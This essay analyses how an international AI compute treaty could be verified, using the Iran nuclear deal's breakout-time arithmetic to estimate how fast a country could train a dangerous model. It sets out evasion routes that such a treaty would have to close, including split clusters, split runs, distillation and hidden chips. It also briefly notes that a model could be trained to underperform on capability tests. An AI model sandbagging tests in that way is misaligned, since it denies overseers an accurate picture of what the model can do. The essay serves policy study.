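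The choice of number format can greatly change how many chips a cap allows. Suppose a new chip does 2,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 4,000 at 8 bits and 12,000 at 4 bits. Its TPP is 32,000 at 16 or 8 bits and 48,000 at 4 bits. A cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents would allow 495 of these chips if inspectors rated them at 16 bits, but only 330 at 4 bits. Using the highest figure is safer because developers may learn to train well in formats they now use mainly for running models.

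Testing chips at their fastest settings avoids a weakness in the centrifuge procedure, which rated each cascade at settings Iran chose. A manufacturer might still request a lower rating for chips it has slowed down with software. Inspectors should refuse unless they can confirm that nobody can reverse the change. Negotiators with Iran faced the same problem when they considered letting it keep 10,000 centrifuges but repiping them to do less work.

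Peak speed is the safer basis for a cap, even though it overstates what chips achieve in practice. Training typically uses only about half of a chip's peak speed or less, but owners can raise that share with better software, without changing the chips.

The number of chips allowed should be the cap divided by the chip's latest rating, however high that rating goes. Under a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents, an owner could have 2,000 chips rated at 5 H100-equivalents each, or 500 rated at 20. If the rule guaranteed at least 2,000 chips, as Iran's long-term plan guaranteed at least 2,500 centrifuges, chips rated at 20 would provide 40,000 H100-equivalents, four times the cap. New chip models should stay in monitored storage until they have a rating.

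### Limiting unmonitored clusters

The MIRI draft's main hardware limit applies to clusters. Any set of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. The draft doesn't cap the total number of chips a country may hold, but it lets the treaty's governing council limit annual production.

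A cap on the combined capacity of connected chips at unmonitored sites limits how fast anyone can train a model out of sight of inspectors. Under the Iran deal, finding a centrifuge hall at an unlisted site was enough to prove a violation. Inspectors who found a room of AI chips would also have to work out the chips' combined capacity and whether they were connected to chips elsewhere.

The obvious way to cheat is to divide a large cluster into small ones. A hundred groups of 16 H100s could together do in about a week what one group would do in two years, if the slower links between them caused no delay. To prevent this, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a task together. Under the last test, groups working together over even a slow connection would break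 the rule, but inspectors would have to find the separate groups first.

Clusters near the draft's limit of 16 H100s would be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to locate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, or 625 times the draft's limit. MIRI concedes, in a post explaining its thresholds, that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

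The draft's schedule reflects the difficulty. One article gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents is expected to take until the second year. A government that searched at that pace would miss the deadline and be in breach. Setting a separate deadline for each size of cluster, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an alternative, would fix this.

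The limit of 16 is also a judgment call. *Article II*, a parallel version of the treaty's definitions, notes that 16 is twice the number the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called clearly safe. The draft would let its technical body lower the limit, perhaps to eight.

### Training runs, capabilities and stored weights

A limit on FLOP per training run restricts the size of each run, whatever hardware the developer uses. Under the MIRI draft, developers would submit their code, data and a FLOP estimate before starting any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would monitor the run and could ask for copies of the model during training. They could repeat parts of the declared work to check that it gave the declared result.

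A meter on the chip would be more convenient. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that H100s already have counters that track FLOP, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner could access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to deploy enough of them. Software can also recognize AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to disguise the work.

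Developers could try to lower the count by using shorter numbers. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one, and a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two.

Splitting the work into several runs is harder to prevent. The draft sets its limits per run and doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A cap on enrichment level doesn't have this problem, because uranium that has been through a cascade five times is measurably more enriched, however the operator describes the process. A FLOP limit should therefore apply to all of a model's training, including the training of any earlier model it started from. It also needs a rule for distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

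MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but developers can measure it only after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. Test results also depend on how well the testers draw out what a model can do. Better prompts could make an old model much more capable in practice, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Capability tests are therefore imprecise, but the MIRI draft puts them to reasonable use. They help decide whether to revise its other limits, including the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size and the restrictions on research. The draft's technical body could also pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

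Stored weights resemble a stockpile of enriched uranium because they let a developer skip most of the work. But Iran gave up its uranium when it shipped it to Russia, whereas a developer who hands over a set of weights can keep a copy. Inspectors could guard the weights of a model that had never left one facility, but many developers have already released theirs to the public. The MIRI draft accepts that people will go on using these models but limits further training of them.

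### How the limits in the MIRI draft fit together

The draft has three FLOP thresholds. The cluster limit is meant to make it slow to reach them on unmonitored chips. At 16 bits and 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s do:

16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 158 million seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent of peak speed, which reduces the time to two years. The table gives both results for each threshold.

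| Threshold | Rule | Time at 16 bits, 40 percent | Time at 8 bits, 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval from US and Chinese inspectors | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No larger runs on a model that has already had its initial training | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No larger runs at all | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit gives good protection against training a large new model in secret, since that would take two to five years and few people would run the same job for that long. It gives much less protection against secretly improving a released model, which could take as little as 73 days. To stretch those 73 days to two years, the limit would have to fall to 1.6 H100s, which inspectors could not realistically enforce. The middle threshold therefore depends mainly on informants and the ban on research.

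Newer chips could also weaken the cluster limit. TPP gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, while the FLOP thresholds count all operations equally. If a cluster at the same TPP limit used chips that double their speed again at 4 bits, it could do 10^24 operations in about a year at 50 percent of peak speed. Drafters could avoid this by using the same weighting for chips and training runs.

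The draft restricts research because better algorithms would make all of these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training methods, training spread across separate sites, and better AI chip design and manufacturing. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list.

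A ban on research into new training methods would be the counterpart of the limits on testing new centrifuges, but it would be much harder to check, because a new method may never produce a physical object that inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring known researchers is conceivable, but monitoring a small group working in secret is not. The later paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could also show people how to evade it.

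Some details improve on the Iran deal. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, while the deal's Annex I never said whether a broken centrifuge counted as a spare. Governments would update their registers of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters, although a government determined to leave could refuse.

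MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same thresholds and says that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The strict threshold is therefore well below the amount of compute developers already use. MIRI justifies such a low number by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that algorithms will have improved by the time a treaty takes effect. One can reply that existing models above the threshold haven't caused a catastrophe, so the limit would block some harmless ones. Both points are fair, and the choice of threshold depends on how much benefit governments would give up for a margin of safety they can't measure.

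### What other proposals would check

Compute caps were proposed before the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, made one its main provision. Verifying a cap has been the harder problem. In 2023 Mauricio Baker drew on the history of nuclear arms control to argue that governments could verify limits on AI chips if they prepared early enough.

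Koopmanschap and Barten compare the methods in eight later proposals. They cite Wasil and colleagues (2024), who relied on methods familiar from arms control, such as satellites, inspectors and informants. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who added tamper-proof cameras, devices on or beside the chips, and cryptographic proof of what a developer had trained. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations, but only two would cap chip production. Only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities.

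Most of this work concerns chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first on hidden chips as the limits get lower, but they find that the proposals focus less on these. Inspectors could still monitor declared chips at any limit, at a higher cost, but buildings that house small hidden clusters are hard to tell from ordinary ones. The Iran deal had a similar imbalance, with precise limits at Natanz and much less certainty about undeclared sites.

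Ansari also concludes that the chip-level tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. A first agreement would therefore do better to rely on inspectors, chip registers and cameras than on meters that nobody has built. Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no device can be completely tamper-proof.

### Thresholds already in law

Several laws use FLOP thresholds to trigger duties, not to cap training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. According to a reader's comment on MIRI's post, California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. That is a hundred times the strict threshold in MIRI's draft.

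President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required reports on clusters that had fast connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At 16 bits, that threshold is about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times the MIRI draft's cluster limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Ansari points out that these rules depend on figures the companies report themselves, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. Relying on self-reporting may be tolerable when crossing a threshold only means more paperwork. Under a ban, a developer that used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would have a much stronger reason to report 9 × 10^23.

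The two kinds of threshold also need to move in opposite directions. Advisers to the EU have recommended raising its threshold to 10^26, because training runs are growing and the law is meant to single out the largest models. A cap meant to prevent a particular capability would have to fall as algorithms improved, so a treaty couldn't simply turn the EU's threshold into a ban.

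## Calculating a breakout time for AI limits

An AI breakout time would be the time a government needed, after deciding to break the limits, to build a system that the parties had agreed was too dangerous to build. The calculation would start from the chips and models that the limits permit, just as the Iranian one started from permitted centrifuges and uranium. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need two to five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. This is only part of a breakout calculation, because it covers one hidden cluster and a government could use everything its country has.

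The endpoint of a breakout is harder to define for AI than it was for Iran. Experts disagreed about whether a bomb needs 13 kg or 25 kg of uranium, but they were measuring the same thing. Negotiators of AI limits would first have to agree on which abilities make a system too dangerous, and then estimate how much computing it takes to produce them.

### Proposals that borrow the idea

One proposal for pausing frontier AI, published online in September 2026 ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, copies the Iran deal's method. Under its limits, a skilled team with ample resources should need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The main dangers it covers are AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that enables biological attacks.

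The long target provides a safety margin. If the parties aimed for three years but badly misjudged the rate of progress, they might still have one year, which the proposal treats as the minimum for slow-moving institutions. A breakout time also lets negotiators trade the number of chips against the capability of the permitted models. For example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting only Anthropic's less capable Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

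The proposal would tighten both limits as circumstances changed. If someone leaked a better training method, the treaty's authority could order developers to destroy the strongest permitted model. If someone released a model above the ceiling, the authority could cut the number of chips each owner may hold. But the author thinks self-improving AI is only one or two years away, so a target breakout time of two to three years would probably mean destroying some existing models. Inspectors would then have to confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

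In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in June 2025 while Iran was being bombed, the policy researcher Miles Brundage was more cautious about how long an AI breakout would take. He supports an international inspectorate that has a reputation for neutrality and access to the largest data centres, and he thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But he points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and that this did not prevent the war.

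Brundage thinks the most dangerous AI activities might take months or more, but that some important changes could take hours, minutes or even seconds. He also expects inspectors to struggle to tell whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its work. A cap on chips can't lengthen a breakout that needs hardly any computing, so the calculation is useful only for dangers that require a long training run.

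### A worked example

For those dangers, the basic equation is simple:

breakout time = (D − H) / (N × s × u)

D is the FLOP needed to train the dangerous system, and H is the FLOP saved by starting from a permitted model. N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip, and u is the share of that speed achieved in training.

Suppose that D is 10^26 FLOP, a purely illustrative threshold. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed does:

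990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds = 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year

Reaching 10^26 FLOP in one year takes about 8,000 H100s. A treaty that capped training runs but let a country keep 200,000 H100s would give far less than a year's warning. Those chips could do 10^26 FLOP in 15 days, or 5 × 10^26 in 73 days.

The table starts from 8,000 H100s with no head start and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

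| Assumption | Months to the dangerous system |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 |
| The system needs 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 |
| The system needs 10^27 FLOP | 120 |
| Training uses 8-bit numbers at 50 percent of peak speed | 4.8 |
| A permitted model saves 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.4 |
| Three sites of 8,000 H100s work together | 4.0 |
| Better methods cut the FLOP needed to a third | 4.0 |
| Better methods cut the FLOP needed to a sixth | 2.0 |
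| Permitted model, three sites and a cut to a third, together | 0.9 |

No single change in the last row would bring the breakout time below four months, but all three together would reduce it to four weeks. Drafters should therefore test the limits in combination. Experiments, failed runs and data preparation would lengthen the breakout time, much as repiping the cascades would have for Iran.

The head start is the least certain of the three. Every kilogram of low-enriched uranium saves a known amount of work, but no such rule exists for models. An old model built with outdated methods might save fewer FLOP than it took to train, though training a new model on the old one's outputs might save more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the training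 compute. But this technique mainly helps a developer catch up with the older model, so it would be most useful to a country that didn't already have the permitted model's weights.

The row for three sites assumes that the links between them cause no delay. If slow links wasted a fifth of the computing, the breakout would take five months instead of four. A limit on each site therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the country's total.

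Hidden chips would shorten the time further. A cluster of 8,000 H100s is slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably, so a country might hide enough chips for a one-year breakout in a single building.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is much more optimistic about hidden chips. Its Plan A describes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The project calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

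The hidden chips look far more dangerous under the worked example's assumptions. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, so 1.5 percent is about 300,000. If one country had a tenth of those and each was as fast as an H100, it could do 10^26 FLOP in just over three months. The two results differ so much largely because their endpoints differ, and a breakout time means little without a stated endpoint. The AI Futures Project is estimating the time to an intelligence explosion that gives one country a decisive lead, which is much further off than the end of one training run.

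### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms and training data reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls threefold in a year, 2,700 H100s could do what 8,000 did before. If it falls sixfold, 1,300 would be enough.

Many published estimates of algorithmic progress are around threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three to four times a year, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, citing a 2024 study. Several newer estimates are higher.

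Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family used the same methods at different scales. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of:

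e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a factor of 4, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement per year. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached it with the least compute so far and draws a line through them. The median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. The post forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

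MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers can cheaply match a level of capability that someone has already reached, so it is most relevant if the parties ban a kind of system that already exists. If they ban a kind nobody has built, the rate of progress at the frontier is a better guide.

Epoch AI's more recent article warns that lines like MIRI's often rest on a handful of models and have occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a lower rate of about 2.5 times a year. But that paper is mainly about the compute needed to run a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train one.

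The next table applies these estimates to a limit that originally gave a breakout time of 12 months.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Breakout time after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | 4.8 months (1.6 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2 months (1 week to 12 months) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 5 weeks (1 week to 6 months) |
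| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 18 days (2 days to 6 months) |

In the dispute over Iran's stored centrifuges, the two sides' estimates were 7 and 12 months, which differ by a factor of 1.7. The two ends of Epoch AI's range alone lead to results that differ by a factor of 25 after one year, and the gap would widen every year after that. The Iran dispute was also easier to investigate, because inspectors could examine the stored machines and pipework but can't examine methods that nobody has discovered yet.

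A cap on compute might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade could be only 20-fold (1.35 times a year), compared with an existing estimate of 22,000-fold (2.7 times a year). Developers limited to small runs could therefore miss the full benefit of new methods. But the experiments used very small models, and Epoch AI cautions against extrapolating from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Data quality also matters, and AI that helps with research could speed up progress again.

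Progress in training methods can shorten a breakout already under way. Suppose a limit gives a nominal breakout time of three years, and methods elsewhere improve threefold a year. A country could prepare for 13 months, adopt the best methods then available and finish training in another 11, taking two years in total. At sixfold a year, the total would be 18 months. Meeting the September proposal's target of two to three years would therefore require a tighter chip limit than the basic equation suggests, unless the treaty also stopped research on better methods.

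### What a year would have to cover

Governments would have to detect a breach, confirm it, agree on a response and carry it out before the breakout was complete. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for two countries that have paused AI development. The response comes in time only if detecting the breach and acting on it together take less time than the cheating country needs to catch up with the leader.

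In Gan's example, the follower country is six months behind the leader. If it cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But the agreement lets the stock of chips grow, and both countries' computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. Even without better algorithms outside the cheating country, the catch-up time would fall to 8.6 months if the cheating started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Detecting a breach after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

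The inputs are illustrative, and the endpoint is catching up with a rival rather than building a dangerous system. Still, the model shows why a one-year breakout time shouldn't be treated as a year's warning. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detecting cheating within 12 months is enough to deter it, because a country that gets caught loses most of the benefit. But a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would be willing to pay for, that chance is still about 51 percent under the formula.

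How much time governments need also depends on how they plan to respond. Under the Iran deal, they wanted time to stop Iran. In Gan's model, the country that discovers cheating restarts its own AI development, which protects its position but brings back the race. The example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and a 10 percent chance if both keep to the pause. A year could be long enough to restart a programme but too short to make the other country stop.

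Restarting would take time as well. Gan assumes that it is immediate, and calculates that voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months before the response window becomes too short. If restarting took three months, cooperation could last only about seven months. Plan A includes a five-year pause, which on these assumptions would require much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing or some other change.

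Who has agreed to respond also matters. In 2026, Amodei and the AI Futures Project both proposed pacing AI development, and Gan notes the common objection that a country restraining its own companies could lose its lead. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, according to a summary of his interview by Rodriguez and Cox. Until China agreed, the United States would have to respond alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

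An agreement between the United States and China would make them obvious partners in monitoring other countries, but no outside authority could stop either of them from cheating. Each would have to decide in advance how to respond if the other did. Sanctions could take months to have an effect, and an attack by one nuclear power on another's data centres would be far more dangerous than the strikes on Iran were. The time allowed for a response should therefore be based on a plan of specific steps, and set at a year only if those steps could be completed in that time.

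### Fixed limits or scheduled revisions

A fixed cap is simple to check, and neither side can reopen it whenever relations worsen. But if the computing requirement fell threefold a year, a cap set for a three-year breakout would guarantee at least one year of computing time for only 12 months. That period would be seven months if the requirement fell sixfold a year, and less than six months if it fell tenfold. A fixed cap would therefore suit a short pause better than a pause meant to last a decade.

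Alternatively, the parties could lower the cap on a schedule. The table shows how many H100s a country could keep at each annual review if the parties wanted it to need a year to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8,000 | 2,700 | 890 | 300 |
| 6 times | 8,000 | 1,300 | 220 | 37 |
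| 10 times | 8,000 | 800 | 80 | 8 |

A schedule like this can't continue for long. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and the cap would reach that level after four years if it fell threefold a year, or after two and a half years if it fell sixfold. *Introducing Plan A* warns that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a few scattered academic computers can train a dangerous system. Limits on research could delay that point, and if they work, the cap should fall more slowly.

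Each reduction would also leave surplus chips for the parties to deal with. At threefold, the first cut would remove 5,300 H100s from use. If they stayed in storage in the same country, the breakout time would hardly improve, because the country could put them back into use, as Iran could with its stored centrifuges. The treaty should require owners to destroy surplus chips or send them somewhere the country couldn't easily retrieve them.

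Inspectors could adjust the schedule by measuring progress in training methods. Each year, a technical body could train a small reference model with the best known methods and compare the FLOP needed with the previous year's figure. But small tests would underestimate improvements that mainly help large runs, so the parties would need to add a margin or allow a few larger tests under close supervision. Neither small nor large tests would capture secret improvements.

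Someone would then have to decide what to do with the results. Under MIRI's draft, the parties can change the FLOP thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and the September proposal calls for its authority to act as soon as a new method leaks. Plan A instead has a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. A higher ceiling would give a cheating country a larger head start, so the chip limit should fall when the ceiling rises unless the parties have evidence that the original endpoint is no longer dangerous. A critique of the plan, *AI 2040*, says the deal has no procedures for making decisions.

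If every revision needed agreement, as most decisions of the Iran deal's Joint Commission did, a country that benefited from the existing cap could block a reduction. A safer default, modeled on the Iran deal's rule for restoring sanctions, would lower the chip cap on the scheduled date unless both countries voted to postpone the cut. A deadlock would then tighten the limits. However, one country could force a reduction that wasn't needed, so postponement should depend on published test results as far as possible.

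On balance, a scheduled reduction is better than a fixed cap for any pause longer than about a year. The timing of the cuts matters because, at threefold a year, a 12-month breakout time would shrink to about seven months halfway to the first annual review, and to four just before it. Quarterly cuts would keep the breakout time above nine months at that rate. To keep it at 12 months or more with annual cuts, the parties would have to start with 2,700 H100s instead of 8,000.

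## Where AI compute differs from centrifuges and uranium

The breakout calculation for AI has the same form as the one for Iran, but its inputs behave differently. In an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants, although the material that chips process is data. They found the comparison encouraging because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades. They also listed places where it fails, and some of these matter more now than in 2024.

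### The computing needed for a capability keeps changing

Enriching natural uranium into enough material for one bomb takes about 4,800 SWU. A better centrifuge does this work faster, but the amount of work is the same if the tails assay is the same. By contrast, no physical law sets the FLOP needed for an AI model of a given capability.

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judged that it probably took less compute to train. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of data, then post-train it to improve particular skills. Until recently, most used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to post-train models to reason, which let developers reach the same performance with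 roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

In Epoch AI's illustration, a new technique cuts the cost of pre-training a model of the same capability from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million, so the total falls about ninefold. If a chip limit had put the original model 12 months away, the technique would have brought an equivalent model within six weeks.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if it had followed the trend of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI estimates that its actual training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifteenth of that, though it labels the estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as xAI's Grok 4 from the previous July. Epoch AI estimates that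 Grok 4 took 86 times as much computing to train, though that figure is also speculative.

These comparisons cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thought OpenAI probably used more compute in total, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because its spending on research compute had grown from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, since developers couldn't keep expanding post-training so quickly for much more than a year.

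Computing still matters, but the final training run is a poor measure of it. This mainly weakens a limit on FLOP per training run. A cap on all the chips a developer holds would also slow the experiments that lead to a method that needs less compute, but it couldn't stop other developers from using the method once they knew about it.

### No capability level corresponds to weapon-grade

Uranium enriched to 90 percent has few uses, so a government that makes it has to explain why. Sastry and colleagues note that a highly capable model has a much wider range of uses, which makes its owner's purpose harder to infer. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, used Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An engineer could use the same skill to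 decide which flaws to fix first.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments keep regulating compute because it suits the way they already enforce export controls, through thresholds, shipping licences and audits. Officials can count hardware without settling which uses of AI are dangerous. The criticism is fair, but it partly applies to uranium too. A bomb is theoretically possible with uranium enriched to 20 percent, and experts disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs. Negotiators could leave these questions open because the 3.67 percent enrichment limit was well below any level usable in a bomb.

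Drafters of AI limits could also choose a level well below the suspected danger, as MIRI does in its draft treaty, but it would be harder to know whether that level was low enough. Higher enrichment always brings uranium closer to bomb material, while a model can be weak overall and still be dangerous in one field. Sastry and colleagues warn of specialized models that need little compute. A general capability score or a FLOP threshold could miss these models.

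A ceiling on capability would therefore need a separate test for each danger it is meant to prevent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Hickey's suggestion, based on a Cold War treaty that banned a class of missiles, to make restricted AI systems technically easier to distinguish from permitted ones. That might help inspectors apply a ceiling, but the parties would still have to agree on its level.

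### Weights can be copied

A developer who hands over a model's weights can keep a copy, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Sastry and colleagues found no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Information about bomb design has spread before, but it often isn't enough to build a bomb, because the material is so hard to make. Released weights are the finished product, so someone with moderate skill in machine learning can use them without the computing power that training required.

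The time between a closed model and an open one of similar capability shows how long control over weights lasts at present. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by looking back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on one index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

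Open models are further behind in cyber capabilities, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| What the comparison covers | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Average of the best open models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
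| Cyber capability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cyber capability, model released in June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post that compares public and private tests, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the outside companies that host open models for private tests run them badly. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. In cyber, though, open models appear to have caught up somewhat, since AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

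A treaty that destroyed every closed model would set developers back only to the best open model, which is roughly three to seven months behind at the 2026 rate of progress. Under a tight chip cap, they would need longer than that to regain their previous capabilities.

This difference weakens a limit on stored weights, the counterpart of the uranium stockpile cap, more than any other limit. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights. Their draft limits only further training of these models, which leaves the public with more capability as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A limit on large clusters wouldn't affect people who only run such models.

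Drafters can still ban the release of new weights, but the ban has to start before a dangerous model is released. The Iran deal's negotiators could have existing uranium shipped out of the country, so a later deal would only have meant a larger shipment.

### Capability gained outside the main training run

Iran could have avoided the enrichment limits by making plutonium, but that required a suitable reactor and a reprocessing plant, which the deal restricted separately. By contrast, a developer getting around a limit on AI training would use the same chips and models that ordinary AI work uses.

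Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in pre-training. For Kimi K2.5, 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft would require approval for a run of that size, but 16 unmonitored H100s could finish it in 6 to 15 weeks, depending on the number format and efficiency.

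If the FLOP count includes only a new model's own training, a developer can benefit through distillation from the compute used to train a stronger model without counting it. Epoch AI raises the same issue about data that a large model generates for a smaller one. Counting the larger model's training too would close this gap in principle, but inspectors would have to prove where the data came from.

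Developers can also use more computing when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and selecting the best. Producing 100 answers takes about 100 times as much computing as producing one, but adds nothing to the training total. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who treat this as a loophole in training thresholds.

All these methods weaken a limit on FLOP per run and make a cap on total chips more important. A country with few chips could use a lot of compute on some difficult questions, but it would need that much each time and couldn't run millions of copies that way. Distilling a closed model also requires access to its outputs, which its owner can restrict.

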